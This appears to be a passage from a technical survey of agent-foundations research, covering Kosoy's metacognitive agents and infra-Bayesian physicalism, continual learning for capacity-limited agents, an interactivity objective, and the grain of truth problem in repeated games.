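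The two also disagreed about which goals a theory of rational agents has to allow. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button at some point, no matter when. It can always put this off until tomorrow without ever having definitely failed. Demski argued that an agent with beliefs from logical induction would eventually press the button. If it presses today, the probability that someone ever presses it is almost 1. To keep waiting, the agent would have to believe that waiting makes a press even more likely. But Demski expected that if nobody ever pressed the button, the agent would keep assigning some fixed probability to nobody ever pressing it, which would make waiting look worse. Kosoy wanted a rigorous theorem and was sceptical of goals that depend on an endless future.

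Demski thought that human values might depend on an endless process too, because people keep revising their preferences as they think about them. He concluded that simple models of an AI learning what a person wants should treat the person as a radical probabilist, whose preferences can change through thought alone. Kosoy was not convinced, and could also imagine that human values are more or less fixed and that people deliberate about them partly for show, because it helps them deal with others.

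## How can beliefs about computations be joined to beliefs about the physical world?

An agent connected to a computer can learn both what programs output and what happens in the world. To use one to predict the other, it needs hypotheses that cover both. Kosoy has worked on two theories of such hypotheses. One, the theory of metacognitive agents, keeps the usual boundary between agent and environment but extends the agent's hypotheses to cover the results of programs. The other, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021, removes the boundary, so the agent has to find itself in the world it describes.

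Both theories use computational universes, each of which assigns an output to every program. If there were only two programs, each printing 0 or 1, there would be four computational universes. Only one of these universes is mathematically possible, but the agent cannot tell which until it has run the programs. Some programs never stop and so have no output. Kosoy told Filan that the theory can give them an imaginary output, because the agent will never see evidence about it.

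A designer can rule out some computational universes in advance, such as those in which two programs that differ only in variable names give different outputs. But the designer can't rule out all the impossible ones, because that would leave only the true assignment of outputs to programs, which no program can compute in full.

### The core and the envelope

A metacognitive agent has a core, the algorithm that learns and chooses actions, and an envelope, the computer the core can use. At each step, the core sends an action to the world and a command to the envelope, and receives an observation from each. Kosoy dropped the earlier name for this setup, Turing reinforcement learning, because "reinforcement learning" suggests an environment without traps.

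A hypothesis for such an agent maps each policy to a credal set over pairs consisting of a computational universe and a history. Kosoy calls this a metalaw, since it is a law with the outputs of programs added. A metalaw can link a program's output to events without specifying what that output is. For example, the ferry captain's hypothesis allows only pairs in which the depth of the harbour at noon equals the output of the tide program.

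A standard agent can't use a true description of its world if it can't compute the description's predictions. A metacognitive agent can, because its hypotheses may refer to programs it hasn't run. It can even adopt the short hypothesis that the world is a random draw from AIXI's prior. If the world is computable, the agent's remaining uncertainty can then be entirely about computations. The setting is still nonrealizable, because the agent has no complete and correct hypothesis about those computations. But it can rerun a program as often as it likes, which it can't do with the world.

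### Which standard should the agent meet?

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers every morning. A program takes the number of the day as input and prints 0 or 1. If it prints 0, the left lever pays 1 and the right lever pays nothing. If it prints 1, the right lever pays 1 and the left lever pays nothing. Running the program costs 0.1 in electricity. The agent's hypothesis includes all of this but doesn't specify the program's outputs, and the agent has no private source of randomness.

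We could treat the core and the envelope as one ordinary agent and judge it by an ordinary law about the levers. There are two natural ways to get such a law from the metalaw, and one is to ignore the computations. The resulting law specifies that one lever gives a reward each day but not which one, so Murphy can always make the chosen lever lose. The highest guaranteed reward is 0, and an agent that pulls the left lever every day without running the program has no regret.

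The other way is to assume that the agent already knows every output. The best policy then earns 1 a day, and an agent that runs the program each morning has a tolerable regret of 0.1 a day. But if the program takes a thousand years to run, the agent is still compared with a policy that earns 1 a day, even though the agent cannot find out in time which lever gives the reward.

The metalaw itself gives a third standard, which is the most that the agent can guarantee if it uses the envelope:

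| Standard | Program takes a minute | Program takes a thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the computations | 0 | 0 |
| Let the agent query the envelope | 0.9 | 0 |
| Assume all results known | 1 | 1 |

Kosoy argues that the same holds in general. Ignoring computations usually makes learning no harder, but it sets a much weaker standard. Assuming that all their results are known sets a much stronger standard, which is typically infeasible and leads back to agents like AIXI. She adds that one could in principle restate the standard between these two as an ordinary infra-Bayesian law with offsets, but that the law would be so strange that nobody would guess it without starting from metacognitive agents.

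After comparing standards, we still need an algorithm that meets the right one. One starting point is existing work on how to learn automata, which are simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Some algorithms can identify an unknown automaton efficiently if they can get answers to two kinds of question: what it outputs for a given input, and whether a proposed description of it is correct, with a counterexample if it isn't. The agent can answer the first kind by running a program. It has no direct way to answer the second, but when a plan based on a wrong description does worse than predicted, the failure may provide the counterexample.

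### Rehearsing before acting

Traps make it intractable for an agent to find even the best plan according to its own prior, including when it has only a few simple hypotheses. Kosoy has sketched how a metacognitive agent could deal with this by studying its own predictions before it acts.

Suppose an agent has to get to the other side of a frozen lake every day. It gets a reward of 1 for walking around the lake and 2 for crossing the ice. If the ice is thin, the agent drowns on its first crossing and gets no more reward. The agent has a prior over the ice, the weather and much else, and a program that computes what this prior predicts after any history. It can't check every history, but it can run the program on histories it makes up. In one it crosses on the first day, and in another it waits for a week of frost. The agent loses only computing time when it drowns in a made-up history, so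 it can try dangerous actions there freely.

The agent uses these runs to look for a simple incomplete hypothesis about its own predictions. For example, a small automaton might mark certain actions as safe, and the hypothesis might be that these actions never cause a lasting loss. The agent then plans with this hypothesis instead of the full prior. It can still learn by trial in the real world, as long as it keeps to the actions marked safe.

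Kosoy suggests that the agent continue these rehearsals as observations come in. Suppose it has 100 days left and gives the ice a 60% chance of being thin. Crossing every day is worth 0.4 × 200 = 80, and walking around is worth 100, so it walks around. Then a moose crosses the lake unharmed, and the agent lowers the chance of thin ice to 10%. Crossing is now worth 0.9 × 200 = 180, so it crosses. Kosoy calls such guarantees opportunistic, because the agent can use a simple pattern whenever its current beliefs contain one.

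By its own estimate, the agent still has a 10% chance of drowning. The method can at most bring it close to the best plan under its prior, so a bad prior can still kill it. The method also assumes that running programs is harmless, which would be false for a program that exploited a flaw in the hardware. Rehearsal can also be slow. A 20-step combination lock like the one described earlier needs only about 40 states to track the current step and whether every choice so far was right, but the agent may still have to try about a million combinations in rehearsal. Kosoy thinks that an efficient method probably exists for small finite-state hypotheses under suitable assumptions, but the sketch doesn't include a proof.

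### Learning how to learn

If an agent can learn facts about programs, it might also learn which ways of learning work well. In 2023, Kosoy presented a formal version of this idea, recursive metalearning, in which every hypothesis comes with a prior over more detailed hypotheses that the agent should consider if the first one is true. For example, someone who discovers that a message is in a substitution cipher should next consider which letter stands for which, starting with the most common letters.

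A program can output a hypothesis of this kind, so the agent needs a way to believe that a program's output is true before running the program. Suppose one program prints either 0.9 or 0.2 as its estimate of the probability that a second program prints 1. Before the agent runs the first program, its hypothesis allows any probability between 0.2 and 0.9. If the program then prints 0.9, the hypothesis allows only 0.9.

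The definition has to handle self-reference, because the belief may concern the program's own output. As with Leike's machine, whose output contradicts predictions of it, there may be no consistent answer that is certain, but at least one consistent probability distribution always exists. Kosoy proves this with Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and takes the set of all such distributions as the hypothesis.

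A recursively metalearning agent must have a good enough regret bound. Its hypothesis class must also include these hypotheses about program outputs without making them much more complex than the beliefs they refer to. The proposal defines such an agent but doesn't construct one.

Kosoy also conjectures that the agent would never run out of structure to discover. For every true incomplete hypothesis about programs, there should be a more detailed true one that the agent can't obtain by adding a finite list of results to the first. The last condition excludes rote learning. An agent that memorises 2 + 2 = 4 can predict infinitely many programs of the form "if 2 + 2 = 4, print 0", but it hasn't found any new structure. Kosoy thinks the conjecture is very probable but hasn't proved it.

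### Physics has no place for the observer

A metacognitive agent still frames its hypotheses in terms of its own actions and observations, but theories in physics describe particles and fields and don't specify what a particular camera will record. To use such a theory, a standard agent has to add bridge rules, which translate the state of the particles into the pixels it sees, and its commands into movements of its motors. Kosoy and Appel think these rules are probably longer than the laws of physics.

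Bridge rules also distort which hypotheses look simple. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and all the pixels turn black. The AI might consider the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever the pixels are all black. That condition is very short to describe in terms of pixels, so the hypothesis is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. A physicist would dismiss it because the laws of physics would need a special exception for one camera.

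An agent whose hypotheses cover only its own observations also can't make sense of its own origins. People use the theory of evolution to explain why they exist, and they use the same theory to predict that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. But the agent takes its existence for granted, so there is nothing for the theory to explain.

Long bridge rules may be only a limited problem for Solomonoff induction. If they take a thousand bits to write down, it can learn them after a limited number of mistakes, and they arguably do no harm after that. Kosoy and Appel argue that practical algorithms may be affected far more, because some learning problems take twice as long for every extra bit, as guessing a password does. They also worry about hypotheses in which someone is simulating the agent. A simulator could design its world so that the bridge rules are very short, which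 would make the simulation seem more likely to the agent than the real world. The simulator could then use false observations to manipulate the agent.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis consists of a set of possible physical states and a joint belief about these states and the computational universe. The set of states can differ between hypotheses, so one might describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields. The agent's actions and observations have no special role in either.

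### The bridge transform

To find itself in such a world, the agent has to know which programs the world runs. Kosoy proposes that the world runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different.

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world consists of a single lamp. The hypothesis leaves the output open and gives the following probabilities for the lamp:

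| Output | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Whatever the output is, the lamp is on with probability at least 0.2 and off with probability at least 0.1, which gives an overlap of 0.3. Equivalently, with probability 0.3 the lamp has nothing to do with the program, and with probability 0.7 it is on exactly when the output is 1. Kosoy and Appel proved that in this kind of example, the world runs the program with probability at least 1 minus the overlap, which here is 0.7.

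The bridge transform generalises this to many programs whose outputs may be linked. It adds a third item to each pair of a computational universe and a physical state, namely the set of computational universes that are compatible with what the physical world reveals. In the lamp example, this set contains both outputs if the world doesn't run the program, and only the actual output if it does. The transform keeps every probability distribution over the three items that passes two tests:

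- The actual computational universe always belongs to the set.
- If we replace the actual computational universe according to any rule, and drop the cases where the replacement is outside the set, the original hypothesis still allows the probabilities that remain.

Suppose the output is 1, and consider the claim that the world never runs the program. The set then always contains both outputs, so we may change the output to 0 in every case. This would give "output 0 and lamp on" a probability of 0.9, but the hypothesis allows at most 0.2, so the claim fails. A weaker claim is that the world doesn't run the program in some cases, with a probability of 0.2 for those with the lamp on and 0.1 for those with the lamp off. If we change the output to 0 in only those cases, the probabilities stay within the limits of 0.2 and 0.8, so this claim passes. No larger claim would pass, so the probability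 that the world doesn't run the program is at most 0.3.

The construction depends on Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. Suppose the lamp has nothing to do with the program, and the hypothesis is a single distribution that gives each of the four combinations of output and lamp a probability of 0.25. The world need not be running the program, but the claim that it isn't fails, because changing every output of 1 to 0 would give "output 0 and lamp on" a probability of 0.5, and the hypothesis allows only 0.25. The same claim would fail for nearly every other program. If the hypothesis instead allows any probability for each output, the claim passes.

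Using a single distribution over its own actions also makes the agent choose badly. To evaluate an action, the agent keeps only the part of its hypothesis in which its own program outputs that action. Suppose the distribution gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, and either action would lead to a loss of 10. Restricting the hypothesis to "right" leaves a total probability of only 0.1. Missing probability adds no loss in this theory, for the same reason that Nirvana looks good to the agent, so the agent calculates a loss of 1 for "right" and 9 for "left". It would therefore prefer whichever action it thought it was least likely to take. With Knightian uncertainty about its own action, both actions keep their full probability, and the agent calculates a loss of 10 for each.

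### How the agent finds itself

The agent is a program that takes a history as input and outputs an action. A standard technique called quining can give a program access to its own source code, so the agent can reason about whether the world runs this code.

In the interview with Filan, Kosoy described an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent compares a computational universe in which its program responds to a red room by raising the left arm with one in which the program raises the right arm. If the physical world differs between the two, the world is running the agent's program on the input "red room", so the hypothesis predicts this observation. The agent therefore doesn't need a bridge rule that specifies where its camera is.

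A world may run the agent both on observations of a red room and on observations of a green room. But the number of copies that see the red room makes no difference, and Kosoy argues that this number isn't well defined. Two servers running the agent in separate rooms look like two copies. If we put the servers side by side, or replace them with one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors, it is hard to say when the two copies become one.

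The agent can ignore hypotheses in which it doesn't exist, since nothing it does matters there. A hypothesis that makes its existence likely, as the theory of evolution does for us, therefore has more influence on its choices.

Someone could run the agent's program on a record of events that never happened. If the agent counted the result as its own choice, it would always have to allow for the possibility that its memories were false, and it could never learn from them. Kosoy and Appel therefore hold the agent responsible for its action after a history only if the world has also run the agent's program on every earlier part of that history and the computer has reported only true results so far. They call this definition tentative.

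The agent's losses depend only on which programs the world runs and what they output. A selfish agent can want the world to run its own program with the experience of a pleasant bath as input. An agent that wants paperclips must want the world to run a simulation of physics with many paperclips in it. It can't prefer real paperclips to simulated ones, because the theory doesn't distinguish them. Kosoy accepts that some people will object to this, but says others may find it liberating, since it no longer matters whether we live in a simulation. She later renamed the theory formal computational realism, which is closer to academic philosophers' terms. She notes that it can be seen as a rejection of physicalism, because it treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about computations.

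### What is proved

Kosoy and Appel proved that the bridge transform exists for every hypothesis with finitely many programs and physical states, and that it preserves the hypothesis's original beliefs about both. They also proved that adding detail to a hypothesis never makes it less informative about which programs are running.

Another theorem concerns agents with a clear boundary. If the environment responds only to the agent's actions, the physicalist theory assigns each policy the same expected loss as the ordinary theory. This remains true if the agent has a computer, provided it runs only programs unrelated to its own behaviour. The expected losses can differ when the environment contains a predictor. When the predictor simulates a selfish agent in an imaginary situation, it runs the agent's program, so the agent counts that situation among its experiences.

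The 2021 work contained no regret bounds, but Kosoy told Filan that some simple ones should be provable. For example, if a harmless experiment reveals which world the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. She also said she had a way to express quantum mechanics as a physicalist hypothesis. It uses the standard probabilities for each possible measurement and leaves the correlations between measurements unspecified. She believed this gives the usual predictions of quantum mechanics, but she had worked out the details only for simple special cases.

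Kosoy has since proposed a definition of learning for this theory that draws on metacognitive agents. The agent has a simulator that runs programs, a learner that chooses which programs to run and studies the results, and a controller that deals with the outside world. During training, the learner uses only the simulator, and it then writes a program for the controller. The learner has to learn enough about computations to plan well with the prior it already has, but it doesn't have to learn about the physical world by trial and error, which traps could make impossible.

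The learner has to choose its experiments at random. Suppose it wants to know how often a plan succeeds in simulation and tests only the even-numbered cases. Its hypothesis may allow Murphy to make the plan succeed in exactly those cases and fail in all the others. If the learner uses unpredictable coin tosses to pick the cases, Murphy can't single them out. The definition also ignores any effects that running simulations might have on the world, because an agent that had to worry about them could not experiment freely. Kosoy describes what a good regret bound would look like but doesn't prove that any agent achieves one.

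### Can an agent want a program not to run?

In the lamp example, the hypothesis gives a probability of at least 0.7 that the program runs, but sets no upper limit. The same is true of every hypothesis in the 2021 theory. A description of the world in terms of quantum fields might leave out a finer level of detail at which other programs are running, so the agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't.

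Together with maximin, this restricts what the agent can want. Suppose it loses 10 if the program in the lamp example doesn't run. In the worst case, the program fails to run with probability 0.3, so the expected loss is 3. The agent can reduce this loss by making the lamp depend more closely on the program. Now suppose it loses 10 if the program does run. In the worst case the program always runs, so the agent loses 10 whatever it does to the lamp. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs can never make things worse.

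The principle conflicts with what most people value. The agent can't prefer that the world not run a program, even if the program amounts to a person in agony. For a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome. For any agent, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and creating another world can never be bad, even if the new world contains nothing but misery. Kosoy told Filan that this was the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory.

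In the original work, Kosoy and Appel suggested several replies. One was that people may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution didn't require it and it took us centuries to stop seeing human minds as special. This might explain why we have preferences that the theory forbids, but it doesn't help an agent that is supposed to act on them. Another was that no agent can be certain what follows its death. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, death is no longer the worst outcome. But the agent's attitude to death would then depend on its belief in an afterlife, whereas many people who expect nothing after death still think some lives are worse than none. Kosoy and Appel also considered accepting the principle.

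Kosoy and Appel argued that the practical harm might be small if an AI learned a person's preferences and then applied the principle to them. The AI would choose wrongly between the end of everything and an even worse future, but things would already have gone badly wrong if those were the only options. The danger is greater when the AI has to satisfy several people. It might create one world for Alice and another for Bob, ignoring that Alice's world contains things Bob considers atrocities. They said that this question needs more careful analysis.

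Kosoy later found a way to remove the principle. In the revised theory, a hypothesis directly specifies which programs run, subject to roughly two conditions. If the output of one program determines whether another runs, the first must run as well. If two programs are logically equivalent, both must run or neither. To get such a hypothesis from a physical theory, we assume that a program isn't running unless the theory gives a reason why it must be. In the lamp example, the program then runs with probability 0.7. An agent that loses 10 if the program runs therefore has a worst-case loss of 7 instead of 10, and it can reduce this loss by making the lamp depend less on the program.

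This answer is much better than the earlier replies because it lets the agent have the preferences that the principle excluded. Kosoy thinks a weaker form of the problem remains when the agent has to learn which programs are running. Observations can show that the world runs a program, but they can't confidently rule this out, since the program might be running in some detail nobody has examined. An agent that wants to stop a program may therefore have no guarantee of learning whether it succeeded.

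## How should an agent with limited capacity keep learning?

A metacognitive agent can choose which programs to run, but it cannot store every result or observation. In most learning theory, a learner's policy stops changing once it knows its environment well enough. Researchers in continual learning study agents that never stop learning, some because their world changes and others because they are too small to store everything useful about a fixed world.

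### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024) call the general idea the big world hypothesis. Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, summarises it in its notice of a 2023 talk by Javed: for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy even with unlimited data. The best it can do is track, meaning it keeps an approximate solution that works now and revises it as conditions change. Javed concluded that algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning are promising for such worlds.

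Common benchmarks do not test this, because the agent is usually larger than its world. *Forager* (2026), which introduces test environments for small agents, gives Atari games as an example. Each game needs only 128 bytes of working memory and 4 kilobytes for its program, while a well-known agent that plays them has over 1.7 million adjustable parameters. At four bytes per parameter, the agent is about 1,600 times as large as the game.

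An example shows why a small agent should forget. Suppose a town alternates forever between a 100-day wet season, when it rains on 80% of days, and a 100-day dry season, when it rains on 20%. An agent forecasts the chance of rain each day and can store only one number, its current forecast. After a rainy day it moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards 100%, and after a day without rain it moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards 0%. A forecast of 50% becomes 55% or 45%. Each day's influence on the forecast shrinks by a tenth with every further day, so the agent gradually forgets old data.

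If the agent instead averaged all past days, its forecast would settle near 50% and always be wrong by about 30 percentage points. The forgetful agent is wrong by 60 points when the season changes, but 20 days later it is wrong by only about 7 points on average. Chance also makes its forecast fluctuate by about 9 points. Over the whole cycle, its typical error (the root mean square) is about 17 points. Moving the forecast a hundredth of the way each day would be too slow and give a typical error of 29 points. Moving it half of the way would make it depend too much on the last few days and give a typical error of 24 points.

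A larger agent could store both frequencies and the day of the cycle. It would then forecast the right chance every day and have nothing left to learn. The rule behind the weather never changes, but the small agent has no room to store it, so the chance of rain seems to drift.

Forgetting helps only if conditions last long enough. If each season lasted ten days, the average of all past days would beat every version of the forgetful agent, because the season would change before the agent had learned much about it. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) analyses this trade-off for simple models trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error. The paper relates the trade-off to a quantity called the Critical Task Duration. Its analysis counts the errors a model makes as data arrive, whereas related earlier work measured how much the model had forgotten about old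 tasks.

### Reward within a budget

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose a general objective for such agents. The designer should maximise the agent's average reward over an endless life, subject to a limit on how much it computes at each step:

maximise lim inf (as T → ∞) of E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T] / T

Here R₁ is the reward at the first step, and so on. The lower limit, lim inf, covers cases where the average never settles.

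Under this objective, memory is valuable only if it brings future reward. An agent loses nothing by forgetting a task that never returns, although many continual learning tests would penalise the forgetting. Forgetting a task that does return may also be acceptable if the agent can relearn it quickly. Kumar and colleagues compare this to a programmer who has forgotten a programming language but soon picks it up again for a year-long project. An agent can also benefit from learning how its world changes, for example that people ask about ice cream in summer.

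Capacity limits matter because an agent with unlimited memory and computation could keep all its data and retrain from scratch after every observation. A common compromise is to train a new model each month on the last twelve months of data. Kumar and colleagues consider this wasteful because starting over discards the computation used to train earlier models, and no model can learn anything that takes more than a year of data.

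Rewards in any finite period don't affect the objective, so an agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps and then behaves perfectly gets the same score as one that behaves perfectly from the start. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that speed matters when learning never ends. In one example, an agent chooses between two coins of unknown bias, and at every step each coin may be replaced by a new one. A slow learner loses reward after every replacement, which permanently lowers its average.

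### Measuring what an agent retains

Kumar and colleagues measure an agent's capacity by how much information its memory can hold about the past. They use entropy, which in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible state of the memory. If a memory is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states, its entropy is 10 bits. If it only ever uses eight of these states, equally often, its entropy is 3 bits, although the hardware is the same. Large neural networks typically use only a fraction of their physical capacity to store information from data. Much of the rest makes them easier to train.

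For prediction, Kumar and colleagues compare the agent with an ideal forecaster that has the whole history and unlimited computation. They score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Under this score, the agent's shortfall equals the information about the next outcome that the history contains but the agent's memory lacks, plus the loss from making poor use of the information in memory. An agent with 3 bits of memory can improve on a forecast made without any data by at most 3 bits per prediction.

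Missing information has two causes, which Kumar and colleagues call forgetting and implasticity (the failure to take in something new). Suppose someone tells a porter every morning whether a courier will come to the left or the right door two days later. Both doors are equally likely, and the porter can remember only one message. On Tuesday he still needs Monday's message, about Wednesday, but he also hears a new one, about Thursday. He loses one bit whether he replaces the old message (forgetting) or keeps it (implasticity), so he will have to guess the door on either Wednesday or Thursday.

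The measure counts a loss only if the porter cannot make up for it in time. If someone repeats Tuesday's message on Wednesday, after the first courier has come, the porter loses nothing by ignoring it on Tuesday.

These results show exactly how much an agent loses by having limited memory, but not what it should keep. The analysis of forgetting also assumes that the agent makes the best possible forecast from what it has kept, which real learning algorithms often fail to do.

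### An agent inside a computer

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object to budgets that a designer imposes. Such limits can be arbitrary, and information capacity is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases. Budgets also prevent researchers from making agents larger, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning. Lewandowski and colleagues instead derive the limit from the agent's place in the world.

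Their world is a computation that can simulate any program and in which every part follows the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. A cell's colour after two steps depends on a block of 25 cells, and after ten steps on a block of 441. An agent in this world would therefore need to know about more of the grid to predict its surroundings further ahead.

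The agent is an automaton made of finitely many cells. Some cells receive input, some hold its internal state and some produce output. One function computes the output from the input and the internal state, which corresponds to a policy. Another updates the internal state, which corresponds to a learning rule.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state. The process has countably infinitely many states, so they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The theorem requires the input cells to include every outside cell that can affect the internal state during one update, and an update may take several steps of the grid. The result lets the embedded agent be described in the standard terms of reinforcement learning, although the agent and its environment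 are now parts of a single world.

The automaton has finite memory, so it cannot produce every behaviour. With constant input, an automaton with 1,024 internal states must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. A larger automaton can go longer before repeating, but it must also repeat eventually.

This limit alone doesn't force an agent to keep learning. If the rest of the grid stays blank, even a tiny automaton can predict it perfectly. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore also need the agent to have a goal that rewards continued learning.

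### Interactivity

The goal they propose is interactivity, which measures how much an agent's past helps to predict complex future behaviour. Behaviour here means the agent's inputs and outputs. The definition uses algorithmic complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence:

Interactivity = K(next T steps of behaviour) − K(next T steps of behaviour, given all past behaviour)

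For a future of 1,000 bits, the approximate values are:

| Future behaviour | Complexity alone | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| New coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | Close to 0 |
| Complex, but follows from the past | 1,000 | Close to 0 | 1,000 |

Lewandowski and colleagues state that an automaton's maximum interactivity is at most its capacity plus a constant, and at least a fixed fraction of its capacity minus a constant. They also argue that an agent seeking interactivity meets two requirements from *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024): its finite capacity always limits it, and it does worse if it stops learning.

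No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so their algorithm uses prediction errors instead. The agent has a predictor that estimates a weighted sum of its future behaviour, in which later steps count for less. The error at each step is the difference between the old prediction and an improved one, which combines what has just happened with the predictor's estimate of what will follow. The algorithm repeats this cycle:

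1. Use the policy to simulate the next few actions.
2. Add up the squared errors of a frozen copy of the predictor on these actions.
3. Add up the squared errors of a copy that keeps learning as it goes along.
4. Adjust the policy slightly to increase the first total minus the second.
5. Take one real action and let the actual predictor learn from it.

If the frozen copy has a total error of 50 and the learning copy 20, the estimated interactivity is 30. Constant behaviour scores about zero because both copies soon predict it, and random behaviour scores little because learning does not help predict it. To score well, the agent has to find behaviour that its predictor can't yet predict but can quickly learn.

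In the experiments, the agent had no outside environment and saw only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. It simulated ten actions ahead. The predictor was always linear, and the policy was a network of up to four layers. Some policies used only linear layers, while others also used ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The linear networks sustained their interactivity, and their actions followed a slowly changing wave. The ReLU networks collapsed and produced no predictable pattern. Making the linear networks wider helped a little, and making them deeper helped a lot, but the deeper networks' interactivity also fluctuated more.

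This is weak evidence that nonlinear networks are bad at continual learning. Lewandowski and colleagues note that their method has to calculate through the policy at every simulated step, so a four-layer policy simulated for ten actions acts like a 40-layer network. This can make training unstable and may explain part of the difference. As for the gain from depth, extra linear layers let training change the policy faster, but they don't let it represent more complex behaviour, because several linear layers in a row can compute only what a single one could.

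### Is interactivity a good goal?

Lewandowski and colleagues claim that interactivity measures the capability to adapt, though they call this claim "speculative and philosophical". A music box gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose the box stores 1,000 random bits and plays them in an endless loop. Describing its next 1,000 bits from scratch takes about 1,000 bits, but anyone who has heard one full round can predict them. The box therefore has an interactivity of about 1,000, close to the most its memory allows, although it never learns anything. The result that an automaton does worse if it stops learning doesn't exclude this case, because "learning" there means any change in the automaton's internal state, and the music box changes its state whenever it moves to the next bit.

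The upper limit on interactivity has a related problem. The proof assumes that the agent produces all of its behaviour, but behaviour includes inputs from the world. Suppose a tiny automaton watches a screen that repeats a million random bits. After one full cycle, the inputs can be predicted from the past but still take a million bits to describe without it, so the automaton's interactivity is about a million. The limit then holds only if its constant is large enough to cover the contents of the screen. The argument works better for an agent that sees only its own actions, as in the experiments.

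The version based on prediction errors is harder to satisfy by repetition, since a predictor may learn a fixed loop completely. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that if the policy stopped changing, the predictor could converge and interactivity would fall, but they don't prove that this always happens. The rain forecaster keeps benefiting from new data even though the rule behind the weather is fixed, and a small predictor might likewise keep benefiting from new data if a fixed policy produces a complicated enough pattern.

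Interactivity is also not necessarily connected with reward. The fisherman from earlier does best by fishing lightly every day, which is very simple behaviour. An interactivity-seeking fisherman would prefer an elaborate, changing mixture of light and heavy fishing, even if it depleted the lake. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest adding interactivity to an ordinary reward to encourage exploration, so that it is not the only goal. They also speculate that an agent which sustains a given level of interactivity has the capacity to learn any behaviour at or below that level, including behaviour that maximises reward. The music box is a counterexample if "learn" has its usual meaning.

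### Tracking compared with guarantees

Infra-Bayesian learning also doesn't need a complete model, but it measures success against the reward that a true hypothesis guarantees, so average regret can shrink to zero. Kumar and colleagues use average reward, and when they measure a shortfall, they compare the agent with one that has unlimited computation. Regret by this standard typically persists forever, as does the rain forecaster's 17-point error. Interactivity doesn't measure reward, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the agent does well at any other goal.

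The approaches also treat the undescribed part of the world differently. Kumar and colleagues assign probabilities to everything the agent might observe. They acknowledge that designers usually cannot write these probabilities down for real applications, though the probabilities represent the designer's beliefs and need not fit inside the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues use a deterministic computation that the agent observes only partly. An infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probabilities to what its hypothesis leaves unspecified and plans for the worst case.

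Suppose the rain forecaster can bet each day on rain or on no rain. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet pays 0 and abstaining pays 0.5. The forecaster bets on whichever outcome it considers more likely. It usually bets wrongly for about a week after each change of season and does well for the rest of the season, so it earns about 0.76 a day. An infra-Bayesian agent that knows only that the chance of rain is always between 20% and 80%, and has no secret coin, abstains and earns 0.5. But if an opponent could choose the chance within this range after predicting the agent's bet, the forecaster would earn only 0.2 a day, while the infra-Bayesian agent would still earn 0.5. The infra-Bayesian agent could also do well in ordinary seasons if it had room for a hypothesis that describes them.

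Kumar and colleagues prove how missing information affects prediction, and Lewandowski and colleagues bound the best possible interactivity, but neither result shows that a practical algorithm comes close to the best its capacity allows. Infra-Bayesian theory has stronger results, because its regret bounds apply to particular algorithms. However, most of these bounds don't account for how much computation the algorithms need, and an agent as small as the big world hypothesis assumes may not be able to hold all the hypotheses that an algorithm such as IUCB has to search.

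## Can agents of equal power model one another completely?

An agent smaller than its world has to leave much of that world out of its model. If the world contains other agents like itself, even unlimited memory may not give it a complete model, because each agent acts on its beliefs about the others. In game theory, a player has a grain of truth if its prior gives the other players' actual policies a probability above zero. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses of players who consider exactly those policies.

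### Why best responses escape the hypotheses

Some small sets of policies contain the best responses to their own members. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, in which two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever. Suppose that in each round both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each policy in the set is to cooperate until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who is sure that the other will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, and that policy is also in the set.

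*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that the set stops working if we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. After both players have defected, someone who suspects tit for tat may want to cooperate once, giving up 1 unit of payoff to restart cooperation, but no policy in the enlarged set cooperates at that point.

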